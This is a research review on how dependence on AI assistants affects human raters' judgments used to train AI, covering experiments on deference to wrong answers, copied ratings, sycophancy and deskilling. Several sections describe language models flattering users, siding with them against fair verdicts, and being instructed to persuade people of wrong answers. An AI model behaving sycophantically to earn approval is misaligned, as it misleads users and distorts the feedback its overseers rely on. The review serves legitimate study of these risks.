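The last experiment is closest to a rating task because the AI's answer appeared on screen without anyone asking for it. The share of "I don't know" responses fell from 35% to 1%. If the same happens on a rating form that lets people mark a pair of answers as too hard to judge, raters will seldom use that option, and their guesses will enter the data as real preferences. As the previous section showed, such guesses do most harm when they all favor the same kind of answer, such as the more fluent one.

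These experiments don't show how often AI misleads people in ordinary use, because the questions were selected to make it fail. Participants also had to rely mostly on memory. A rater who can look up the film is better able to catch errors, if they think to do so.

### Feedback, money and time

The third experiment by Shaw and Nave tested whether paying people for accuracy makes them more careful. One group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned right away whether each answer was correct. They rejected the assistant's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% in a group without payment or feedback. When the assistant was wrong, they solved 46% of the puzzles, compared with 31% in the other group.

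Payment and feedback also helped people when they had no assistant. Every participant worked on one puzzle alone, and the group with payment and feedback solved 64% of these, against 42% for the other group. Compared with working alone, wrong advice from the assistant lowered the first group's success rate by about 19 percentage points and the second group's by about 12. The difference between these drops could be due to chance, but there is no sign that payment and feedback made the drop smaller. They seem to have made people think harder in general.

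The experiment also combined payment with feedback, so it can't show which of them mattered. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, varied feedback separately. Participants discussed five questions with an AI model that argued for an answer the researchers had assigned to it. In the first four conversations, the model always argued for the correct answer with some participants and always for the wrong one with others. The researchers then measured how often it changed participants' minds on the fifth question.

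Participants who received feedback after each question followed the consistently right model 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Those who received no feedback followed the right model 38% of the time and the wrong one 48% of the time. Even after four conversations with the wrong model, they had not learned to rely on it less.

Even feedback did not fully protect people from over-relying on the model when they were unsure of the answer. In one experiment, participants learned four times in a row that the model had been wrong, then reached a final question on which they had little confidence. On that question, 61% still adopted the model's answer, compared with about 40% who would have switched by chance. They had noticed its errors, rating their frequency at 5.6 on a 7-point scale. The setup may explain some of this effect, since the researchers had told the model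 to be as persuasive as possible and described it to participants only as "an advisor".

Raters who compare answers to open questions usually have no answer key, so they resemble the group without feedback. Experience with an assistant may not teach them when to distrust it. A programmer learns that an assistant was wrong when the code crashes, but someone who asks it how to handle a quarrel with a sister may never know whether another approach would have worked better. Two people could therefore rely equally on an assistant but differ greatly in how well they judge its answers.

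Financial incentives without feedback had a small effect in the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues. When participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and saw a reminder before every question, they asked for the AI's advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. Their correct answers rose from 11% to 16%, still well below the roughly 27% that people achieved without AI. They declined to answer 8% of the questions, up from 2%, while people who faced the same payments without AI declined to answer 41%.

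Time pressure did not make people much more willing to accept wrong answers. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle reduced accuracy on puzzles with an assistant from 52% to 39%. But people opened the chat about as often with the limit as without it, and followed its wrong answers 72% of the time, compared with 75% without the limit. Across the three experiments, people under time pressure who received a wrong answer rejected it and solved the puzzle only 6% of the time. For paid raters in a hurry, the larger problem may be that working out the right answer takes longer than noticing something wrong with the one given.

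### Checking an AI's labels for pay

The experiment closest to paid rating is in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025). The researchers hired 2,784 online workers in the United States to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each worker saw ten tables, each with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and marked the statement correct or incorrect. (Scope 3 covers indirect emissions from a company's suppliers, travel and similar sources.) The researchers wrote the statements themselves so they could control the errors, and experts had already established the right values.

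The first three statements were all correct for half of the workers and all wrong for the other half. Beck and colleagues expected this first impression to affect how people treated the remaining seven, but it made no clear difference. That fits what Jones and colleagues found when people got no feedback, since a worker who doesn't notice the early errors has no reason to trust the AI less. The workers may also have judged each table on its merits, as they were supposed to. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of workers had no clear effect either. This is limited evidence against incentives, because the bonus was worth only 0.75 pounds and most workers could expect not to get it.

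A week before the task, some of the workers had completed a questionnaire about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those who liked AI more missed more errors and were less accurate overall, even after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. Attitude predicted performance better than any demographic characteristic. Because the questionnaire came first, the task can't have influenced the answers, as it might have in Shaw and Nave's experiments.

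However, only 1,230 of the 2,784 workers had attitude data. The rest performed about as well as those with favorable attitudes, which suggests that an ordinary group of online workers may resemble the enthusiasts more than the skeptics. Attitudes toward AI also can't be randomly assigned, so the skeptics could have caught more errors because they differed from enthusiasts in education, experience with tables or general distrust.

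It is also unclear whether the skeptics were better at telling correct statements from incorrect ones or just more inclined to object. They marked more statements as incorrect, including more of the correct ones. Four of the seven statements that counted were wrong, so objecting often was a good strategy. The table uses made-up rates for two workers to show how the result could change if errors were rarer.

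| | Wrong statements marked incorrect | Correct statements marked incorrect | Accuracy if 4 in 7 are wrong | Accuracy if 1 in 10 is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptic | 65% | 25% | 69% | 74% |
| Enthusiast | 55% | 15% | 68% | 82% |

The skeptic is slightly more accurate in the first case and clearly less accurate in the second, although neither has changed how they judge. Like generosity, a general readiness to object changes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings but cancels out when a rater compares two answers from the same assistant. The attitude result therefore applies more easily to thumbs ratings than to comparisons.

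Beck and colleagues also asked half of the workers to enter the right value whenever they marked a statement as incorrect. These workers objected less often, presumably because objecting now took more effort. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct statements, so their accuracy was no lower (68%, compared with 66% for the others). The difference disappeared after adjusting for the workers' characteristics. The requirement would do more harm where a missed error is worse than a false alarm, as it may be in data meant to teach a model what not to write. A feedback form that asks for an explanation only after a thumbs-down also makes criticism take more effort than approval.

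### Which errors people catch

The workers' success depended on the type of error. They caught 82% of misspelled or invented values, such as one with two digits swapped, and about 77% of values that came from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of errors where the statement broke a rule for what counts as a valid figure, although the rules were on the screen. In one table, the AI's value was correct but looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with a distinction between two ways of counting emissions from electricity, and only 21% of the workers judged it correctly.

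The experiment had no group that extracted values without AI suggestions, so these rates don't show how many errors people missed because of the suggestions. People may have missed some simply because the rules are hard to read. But the rates do show that a single error detection rate can be misleading. In the previous section's example, where raters who miss an error tend to prefer the more polished answer, the correct answer would win 83% of comparisons at a detection rate of 82%, but only about half at 31%. If those assumptions held for the same raters, training on their judgments would reduce copying errors but do almost nothing about errors of rule.

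A capable assistant's remaining errors are more likely to be of the second kind, since current models rarely swap two digits when they copy a number. Raters could therefore do well when a developer tests them with obvious mistakes and still miss most of the errors that matter.

An assertive tone also makes errors harder to notice. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had language models write answers in more and less assertive styles. Raters trusted the assertive answers more and were less likely to spot factual errors in them. This effect doesn't require raters to depend on AI, but dependence could change its strength. People who have read thousands of confident answers from an assistant might come to treat that tone as normal, or they might learn to discount it. The experiment didn't compare raters by how much they used AI, so it doesn't show which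 is more likely.

### When suggestions make people agree

Unlike the tasks in the experiments described so far, much of what raters judge has no right or wrong answer, so the question is whether they still judge independently. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 online workers to label excerpts from recorded community conversations. In the main dataset, residents of New York City talked about vaccines and the COVID-19 pandemic, and workers decided which of 20 themes each excerpt touched on, such as mistrust or the influence of family and friends. Five people labeled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

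Some workers saw only the excerpt. Others also saw the themes GPT-4 had suggested for it, either as a list, as a list labeled as coming from AI, or as options already highlighted on the form. The table shows how much each group's decisions overlapped with GPT-4's suggestions.

| What the workers saw | Overlap when three of five must agree | Overlap when all five must agree |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 40% | 8% |
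| GPT-4's suggestions, in any of the three forms | 81–87% | 28–38% |

Carelessness does not seem to explain the change. Workers who saw suggestions were no faster than the others, although they spent some of their time rating how helpful the suggestions were. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often. They reported more confidence in their work and a better understanding of the community they were reading about. Anyone who judged the quality of the labels by the workers' effort or confidence would have seen no problem.

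The suggestions changed what a reader would conclude about New Yorkers from the results. Without suggestions, the workers found four excerpts out of 200 in which people based vaccine decisions on data. With a list of GPT-4's suggestions, they found 19, which made one of the rarest motives in the conversations appear to be one of the more common ones.

The suggestions also changed how good GPT-4 appeared to be. Schroeder and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels that it finds. GPT-4 scored 0.47 when judged against the decisions of workers without suggestions and 0.79 when judged against those of workers who had seen its suggestions, even though its labels were identical in both cases. Meta's Llama 3.1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way.

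Testing a reward model against raters' choices can't reveal an error that the raters share. Checks on individual raters could make this problem worse. If four out of five raters follow an assistant's suggestion and the fifth judges alone, a developer that removes raters who often disagree with their colleagues would remove the fifth.

The workers judged less independently with GPT-4's help, though these results don't show that their labels were worse. Themes in a conversation are a matter of interpretation, and GPT-4 may have pointed out some that the workers had overlooked. But as workers' judgments become more correlated, the effective number of raters falls, and a majority vote among five workers may reflect little more than the assistant's opinion.

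Letting raters use different assistants might not restore much independence. GPT-4's and Llama's labels had an agreement score of 0.62, higher than either model's agreement with unaided people. Workers who saw suggestions from different models would probably still have shifted their labels in a similar direction. Kohli's finding that nine AI judges were equivalent to only about two independent ones suggests the same.

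The experiment showed people suggestions, which developers don't normally do when they collect preference data. The result would apply to dependent raters working without an assistant only if months of use had an effect similar to seeing a suggestion, for example by giving them a shared idea of what a good answer looks like. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

### Raters who let a chatbot do the work

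Some paid raters do see an assistant's opinion, because they ask for it. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, 2023) gives the best-known early estimate of how common this is. The researchers hired people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to summarize abstracts of medical papers. Using keystroke records and software that recognizes AI-written text, they estimated that 33 to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

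The study was small, and the figure is a poor guide to preference ratings in 2026. Assistants have become much better and far more people use them, which should raise the share. But writing a summary takes much longer than choosing between two answers, so a rater saves less time by handing the choice to an assistant. Developers may also supervise their raters more closely than an anonymous marketplace does.

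This is also harder to detect in preference ratings, because a copied choice leaves only a click and not the text that a researcher could analyze in a copied summary. Asking people directly may not help much. Jones and colleagues told participants not to use outside sources and later asked whether they had, promising that the answer would not affect their compensation. In the first experiment, 1 of 140 people said yes, and in the second, 3 of 144 did. These were psychology students taking part for course credit, and most may well have followed the rule. Workers who fear losing their income have more reason not to admit breaking it.

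A minority of copied choices could change which answer wins. Suppose 30% of raters copy their choice from the same chatbot, which picks answer B, while 60% of the other raters prefer answer A. A then gets only 42% of all choices, and B wins. If five raters judge each pair, copied choices form a majority on about 16% of the pairs. Whether copying makes the data worse depends on whether the chatbot or the human raters judge better.

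### What a single session can measure

All of these experiments were short, and most lasted a single session. They compared people who saw an assistant's answer with people who did not, or people given good advice with people given bad advice. The results are good evidence of momentary deference, meaning that people often accept a wrong answer when an AI offers one, but they are not evidence of dependence. Momentary deference already matters for human feedback, since a rater always has an AI's answer on the screen.

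Shaw and Nave separated people who used the assistant often from those who hardly used it. In the second experiment's group without a time limit, participants who opened the chat for at least two puzzles solved only 20% of the puzzles on which the assistant was wrong. Those who opened it once or never did about as well as people working without AI. This division reflects what people did during one short task, so it doesn't establish who depends on AI in general. Someone who relies on ChatGPT to write emails might enjoy solving puzzles alone, and someone who had never used an assistant might open the chat out of curiosity. The frequent users may also have trusted AI more to begin with, since they reported more trust in it after the task.

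The attitude questionnaire that Beck and colleagues used doesn't identify people who depend on AI either, because heavy users might like AI and miss its errors, or might have seen it fail often enough to become skeptical.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, came closer to measuring dependence because they observed people after taking the assistant away. In randomized experiments, 1,222 people worked on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension, some with AI help that ended after about ten minutes. Those who lost the help then did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. A rater who has just done other work with an assistant might also give up sooner when an answer is tedious to check, though Liu and colleagues did not test ratings.

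An effect that appears after ten minutes may also be gone by the next morning, whereas dependence lasts by definition. To test whether dependence makes people worse raters, researchers would first have to measure how well each person copes without an assistant. They would then plant known errors in a set of answers and have everyone rate those answers without an assistant. If the dependent raters caught fewer errors, the reason could still be that people with weaker skills are more likely to become dependent. To rule that out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to use or not use an assistant for months, or at least measure the same people before and after they became dependent.

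## Experiments on whether flattery and repeated use raise ratings

To learn whether dependence inflates ratings, researchers have to ask people what they think of the answers. Error detection rates don't show this, since a rater can miss an error and still dislike the answer, or spot the error and forgive it because the answer was kindly worded.

Most of the relevant experiments test flattery. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) was an early source of concern. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites it as evidence that people's recorded preferences can favor answers that agree with the user, even when those answers are no more truthful. Later experiments varied the flattery deliberately, which makes it easier to tell what people were responding to.

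### One conversation with a flattering model

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 language models sided with users who asked for personal advice. Among replies that took a clear stance, 39% of those from people endorsed the user's action, compared with about 87% of those from the models. In 51% of disputes where a Reddit community had judged someone to be in the wrong, the models took that person's side. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

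The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States and registered their hypotheses in advance. In the first two, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in one of the Reddit disputes and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the community's verdict. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past with a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot treat each participant's behavior as either reasonable or unreasonable.

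Participants rated flattering replies higher in all three experiments, by about 9 to 15%. In the live conversations, the difference was 0.46 points on a 7-point scale. People also trusted the flattering chatbot 8 to 9% more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. Afterward, they were more convinced they had been right and less willing to apologize or make amends.

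In the imagined disputes, the ratings look inflated because people gave higher ratings to the reply that contradicted the verdict of many independent readers. The live conversations are harder to assess, since only the participant knew what had happened. Some participants may have been in the right, in which case the chatbot that took their side gave the better answer.

The "dependence" in the paper's title refers to participants' own estimate of how likely they were to use the model again. This stated intention doesn't show that they would struggle without the model.

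Prior familiarity with AI did not detectably change the effect of flattery on ratings, trust or willingness to return. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), gives detailed results for two of the experiments. After adjustment for attitudes, personality and demographics, daily users of AI rated replies about 0.2 points lower in one experiment and about 0.1 points higher in the other than people who used AI a few times a month. If heavy use made people rate more generously, daily users should have given higher ratings in both. However, the estimates are imprecise, and daily use does not necessarily mean dependence.

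Attitude to AI predicted ratings better. Each extra point on a scale of favorable attitudes went with a quality rating about 0.3 points higher. Flattery did not raise AI enthusiasts' ratings detectably more than other people's, so the enthusiasts' higher ratings look like general generosity, which cancels out when a rater compares two answers. Participants filled in the attitude questionnaire after rating the reply, so a pleasant reply may have improved their opinion of AI.

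### Praise or the absence of criticism

The unflattering chatbot in the live experiment had instructions to regard the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The gap in ratings may therefore reflect users' dislike of blame rather than a preference for praise. Cheng and colleagues did not test a neutral version, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval.

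Naveed and Fain's experiment suggests that instructing an assistant to be objective can lower its ratings. They instructed three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and gave a fourth, the default, no such instructions. Two hundred people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day workweek should become standard, with one of the versions. On 5-point scales, the objective version scored 0.78 points lower than the default for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. Neither sycophantic version scored detectably higher than the default.

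The default version was already agreeable, matching the user's stated opinion 72 to 80% of the time in tests where a neutral model would match it half the time. When a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the objective version's final answer was correct on 82% of questions, compared with 60% for the default and 9% for the strongly sycophantic version.

If disagreement lowers an assistant's ratings but extra flattery doesn't raise them, training on ratings would discourage corrections without making the assistant increasingly flattering. However, the instructions also changed the model's tone, so people may have disliked how the objective version disagreed rather than the disagreement itself. They were also discussing opinions, while the researchers had measured accuracy on factual questions, so the experiment doesn't show that people would have preferred a wrong answer to a right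 one.

Flattery does raise some ratings when the alternative is a truly neutral model. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, built a neutral model by having a second AI step remove validating language from each reply. In one of their experiments, 391 people discussed a personal problem with either the neutral model or a sycophantic one. Those who used the sycophantic model felt more understood and recognized, but reported getting about the same amount of practical advice and new perspectives as those who used the neutral one.

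In another experiment, 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging model, without knowing which was which, and then picked one to continue with. The sycophantic model was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. That is a reasonable choice for someone who wants comfort. But a reward model trained on such choices has no information about the reasons for them, and may learn to score validation highly even when the user needs a correction.

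None of these teams trained a model on the ratings they collected, so their evidence concerns only how people rate answers.

### A month with an assigned model

Researchers have to follow people for longer to see what happens to ratings when the novelty wears off. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two trials with 3,534 British adults. In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to an AI model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The other 1,506 had a single session and answered more questions about a month later.

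The researchers varied how relationship-seeking the model was. A relationship-seeking model jokes, expresses emotions, confides in the user and claims to have had its own experiences, while a relationship-avoiding one is cold and formal. They controlled this with a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's internal activations as it processes text. They trained the vector on thousands of pairs of answers so that adding it made relationship-seeking answers more likely and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding ones more likely.

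Multiplying the vector by -1, -0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 produced five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, from coldest to warmest. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one version, to emotional or political topics, and to a model with or without a memory of earlier conversations.

The experiment used steering rather than simpler written instructions to be warm or cold, because users can persuade a model to abandon its instructions. When simulated users asked for a different style, models with written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, while strongly steered models shifted by less than 0.25 points.

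Relationship-seeking is broader than flattery, but the steering increased both. The model's average sycophancy score rose from 37% at a steering setting of -1.5 to 89% at 1.5. The trials used a slightly narrower range of settings.

Kirk and colleagues aimed to separate liking from wanting, a distinction from research on motivation and addiction. Liking is the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting is the urge to seek or continue it. The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes as much as ever while enjoying them less and less.

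To measure liking, the researchers had participants rate the model after every conversation on two scales from 0 to 100, one from "dislike" to "like" and the other from "boring" to "engaging". A separate scale ran from "unhelpful" to "helpful". Their main measure of wanting was separation distress. Once a week, participants rated how strongly they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".

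In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. About half of the change came from the relationship-avoiding models, whose ratings rose over the month. The relationship-seeking models' ratings fell by only about 3 points.

For helpfulness, by contrast, the relationship-seeking models scored an average of 0.2 points higher than the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and ratings stayed level throughout the month. Warmth therefore had little or no effect on helpfulness, the rating closest to a judgment of an answer's quality.

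People liked the moderately relationship-seeking version best and rated the warmest one lower. If developers trained on such ratings, they would probably end up with a moderately warm assistant.

Separation distress grew by about 2 points a week across all groups, and faster with relationship-seeking models. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the model, which may explain some of their distress. But those who had used relationship-seeking models also scored about 6 points higher on intention to seek AI companionship in the future.

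### Wanting an assistant more and liking it less

These averages could hide very different people, so Kirk and colleagues estimated a trend in liking and a trend in wanting for each participant.

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Wanting rose** | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| **Wanting fell** | 13.8% | 18.1% |

The 23% who came to want the AI more while liking it less fit a pattern that the researchers associate with dependency. Relationship-seeking models led to about one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people. Among people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking model, there was about one extra case for every 11 people, compared with those who discussed politics with a relationship-avoiding model. The classification uses only the direction of each trend, so it includes people who barely changed. It also doesn't show that anyone struggled to function without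 the AI.

Flattery can raise ratings immediately, but ratings can also fall as users grow more attached, so dependent users don't necessarily over-rate their assistants. For example, people who had emotional conversations with the AI were more likely than people who discussed politics to act on what it told them or wish they could consult it between sessions. This gap in reliance grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. Yet the emotional group rated the AI about 4 points less helpful on average, and their helpfulness ratings declined relative to the politics group's. A developer that marked down the emotional group's ratings because of their reliance might have made the data worse.

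The table implies that liking rose for about two thirds of the people whose wanting rose, but for about 43% of those whose wanting fell. Growing attachment thus went with better ratings more often than with worse ones, but the link is too weak to predict how any particular person's ratings will change.

Each participant talked to the same version of the model all month, so changes in the model can't explain the trends. But the trial doesn't establish which ratings were right. Kirk and colleagues argue that people's first impressions overestimate their long-term approval of relationship-seeking behavior. If so, new users may inflate their ratings more than attached users do, and developers could learn something by asking for ratings later. However, a bored user might underrate a model that is as good as it was on the first day.

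Ratings of a flattering model don't always fall over time. In a three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, 1,364 people either had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model or were in a group without AI. Participants consistently found the sycophantic model more helpful than the neutral one. They also felt increasingly understood by it, whereas people in the trial by Kirk and colleagues felt less understood over time. One possible reason is that people tire of agreement more slowly than of jokes and displays of emotion. The topics may also have mattered, because Ibrahim and colleagues chose situations in which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep, and might particularly welcome agreement.

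### Whether the result holds outside the trial

Kirk and colleagues assigned people to a model, but users normally choose their own assistant and can often adjust its style. People who enjoy flattery may seek out a flattering assistant and keep rating it highly, while those who tire of it can leave. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, a majority picked the sycophantic model, which supports the first half of that argument. But they had exchanged only three messages with each model, and early appeal faded in the longer trial. Without random assignment, though, researchers couldn't tell whether warm models made people attached or were simply chosen by people who were already attached.

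A month is also short compared with the years that some people will spend using an assistant. Twenty conversations of 5 to 10 minutes total 100 to 200 minutes, which a heavy user might exceed in a day. With longer use, the decline in ratings could continue, level off or reverse. The trial also didn't test dependence on an assistant for work, where losing access might have more serious consequences, such as a missed deadline.

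The participants came from the general population, and only 4% of them used AI daily for companionship or emotional support before the trial. People with an established attachment may rate differently. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 110 users of the companion apps Replika and Character.AI, who talked to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. In the first week, they rated it about as intelligent as their own companion. They rated it 0.8 points lower than their companion in the second week, but the gap had narrowed to about 0.2 by the fourth. Their attachment to the new chatbot also fell and then recovered, so liking and wanting seem to have moved together.

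How these users saw their own companion also predicted how they rated the new chatbot. They may have carried expectations from one AI to the next, so that their ratings partly reflected past experience, or they may rate every chatbot generously. The study had no comparison group without AI companions. Only 84 people completed the fourth week, so the recovery may partly reflect less impressed participants dropping out.

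Studying dependent users directly is difficult because researchers don't agree on how to identify them. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. The 74 who described themselves as dependent did not score as dependent on existing questionnaires. They typically said that a chatbot's validation somewhat increased their use, while the others typically said it made no difference. This suggests flattery may influence people who feel dependent more than it influences others, but participants didn't rate any answers in the survey.

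The most serious objection is that participants couldn't choose when to rate. Kirk and colleagues paid them to have each conversation and rate it, and 91% of those who began the conversations stayed to the end. A product gets no ratings from people who have stopped using it, and few from people who rarely bother to rate. Suppose ten people initially rate an assistant 70 out of 100. A month later, five would rate it 50 and have stopped using it, while the other five still use it and would rate it 76. In a trial that kept everyone, the average would fall to 63, but in the product's own data it would rise to 76.

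Heavy users seem more likely to stay. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), people who used a social chatbot more intensively at the start had greater odds of still using it at follow-up (odds ratio 1.95). If heavy users also like the chatbot more than those who leave, the remaining ratings will overstate how much users as a whole like it, even if no one exaggerates. But people who want an assistant more while liking it less would presumably stay too, and their ratings would lower the average. Only records from real products can show which group provides more of the ratings.

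## Studies of what long-term use does to judgment

A rater can notice that an answer is wrong only if they know the subject or know how to check the answer, and people usually keep such skills by using them. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) cites Bainbridge's older observation that automating routine work deprives people of practice, so they are less prepared for the exceptions they still have to handle. Someone who has had an assistant do all their calculations for a year could likewise be less prepared to tell which of two calculations contains a mistake.

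The closest tests of this are from medicine, where researchers have measured doctors' unassisted work before and after months of AI use.

### Doctors who go back to working without AI

Some endoscopists now use AI software that marks suspected growths on the screen as they examine the colon with a camera. In a study described in the review *Augmentation or erosion*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked at 19 experienced endoscopists in four Polish centers. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a relative drop of about a fifth.

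A loss of that size would matter for training. In the earlier example, raters compare a correct answer with a more polished wrong one. If they caught 63% of errors instead of 80%, a drop of about a fifth, the correct answer would win 71% of comparisons instead of 82%, and the trained model would give it 86% of the time instead of 95%.

The main weakness of the Polish study is that nobody randomly assigned doctors or patients. The two periods may have differed in season and in the patients examined without AI.

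*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss. Thirteen endoscopists in Norway performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimeters across.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
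|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results differed significantly between the first and last phases. Six of the 13 doctors did worse afterward, five did better and two stayed about the same.

This trial had no comparison group either, and practice could have hidden a loss of skill. The less experienced doctors' last-phase examinations took place on average 17 months after their first-phase ones, so they had time to improve for other reasons. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues raise the same problem with a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline.

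The two main studies also conflict less than they appear to. In the Polish study, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31%, with a 95% confidence interval of 11 to 47%. For the experienced doctors in Norway, the interval runs from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. A fall of 11 to 24% would fit both, but the comparison is rough because the studies counted different kinds of growth.

Timing may explain some of the remaining difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when the researchers measured their unassisted work, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. They also cite evidence that doctors' eyes move less across the screen when the software is on. If AI use weakens the habit of searching the whole picture, that habit might return quickly, whereas forgotten knowledge would probably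 take longer to recover.

Most people who depend on an assistant resemble the Polish doctors because they keep using it between rating sessions. But the endoscopy software only flags possible abnormalities, and the doctor still does the whole examination. An assistant that writes an entire report leaves its user much less to practice, so the loss of skill could be larger.

### Skills that people never acquire

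The doctors had learned their skill before they had the AI, but many people now start learning a subject with an assistant available. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes deskilling, in which an expert stops practicing and gets worse, from never-skilling, in which a beginner never develops the skill.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested the second possibility in a randomized trial with 52 programmers. All knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The assistant did not make people significantly faster at the tasks.

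The largest gap was in debugging, the part of the quiz most like rating, where people had to find and explain errors in code. Shen and Tamkin attribute the other group's advantage to the errors they ran into and had to fix themselves. However, this comparison of question types was exploratory, and imprecise with 26 people per group.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter more than whether they had it. Four people who repeatedly asked it to find and fix their errors averaged 24% on the quiz. Seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%, about as much as the group without AI. Two who had it write the code and then questioned it about the result averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, the more curious or capable programmers may have asked better questions.

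The trial's main limitation is that it was short. Participants spent half an hour with an unfamiliar library, so they had no skill with it to lose, and the result is about learning rather than decline. It still applies to experienced people, since more than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years. That includes expert raters, who may be beginners in the next subject they rate.

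Other trials of learning with AI point in both directions. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews several of them:

- Bastani and colleagues gave about a thousand high-school students a mathematics tutor based on GPT-4. Their practice scores rose by 48%, but their later exam scores without it were 17% lower than those of students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of solutions improved practice even more and caused no detectable loss in the exam.
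- In a study of 120 people by Barcaui, those who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later than those who had studied without one.
- Contractor and Reyes found the opposite with 211 people. Access to an assistant raised scores on a supervised test without AI by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and most of the gain was still there a week later. The people who gained most had used the assistant for explanations.

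Fan also reviews records from an online learning platform, which suggest that the harmful pattern occurs outside experiments too. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on the kinds of problems it could solve. Their results fell in supervised tests and rose in unsupervised ones. Because the records are observational, other changes over the same years may have contributed.

Fan concludes that nobody has shown that AI is eroding skills across the population, and that existing data can't settle the question. Companies that run assistants can see what millions of people ask for, but not what those people can do without help. Experiments do test people without AI, but only in small groups. Heavy use of an assistant is therefore a poor indicator that a person giving feedback has weak subject knowledge. Two raters with equally long chat histories could have learned a great deal or almost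 nothing, depending on whether they asked for explanations or for finished work.

Even testing people without AI is difficult. In an early pilot of Shen and Tamkin's study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. About 25% still did so in a second pilot, after a warning. The researchers then switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. A developer who tests raters' unassisted skill online would face the same problem, and the raters who depend most on AI might be the most likely to cheat.

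### Surveys of people who use AI

Surveys can include people who have used AI for years but can't separate its effects from earlier differences between those people. Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Each described up to three tasks and reported whether they had thought critically while doing them, for example by checking facts or asking whether the output met their needs. They reported thinking critically in 59% of the 936 tasks.

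People reported less critical thinking when they were more confident that the AI could do the task, and more when they were confident that they could do it themselves. This fits the idea that subject knowledge keeps people checking the AI's work. Some participants also said they had trouble improving the AI's answers in subjects they didn't know well.

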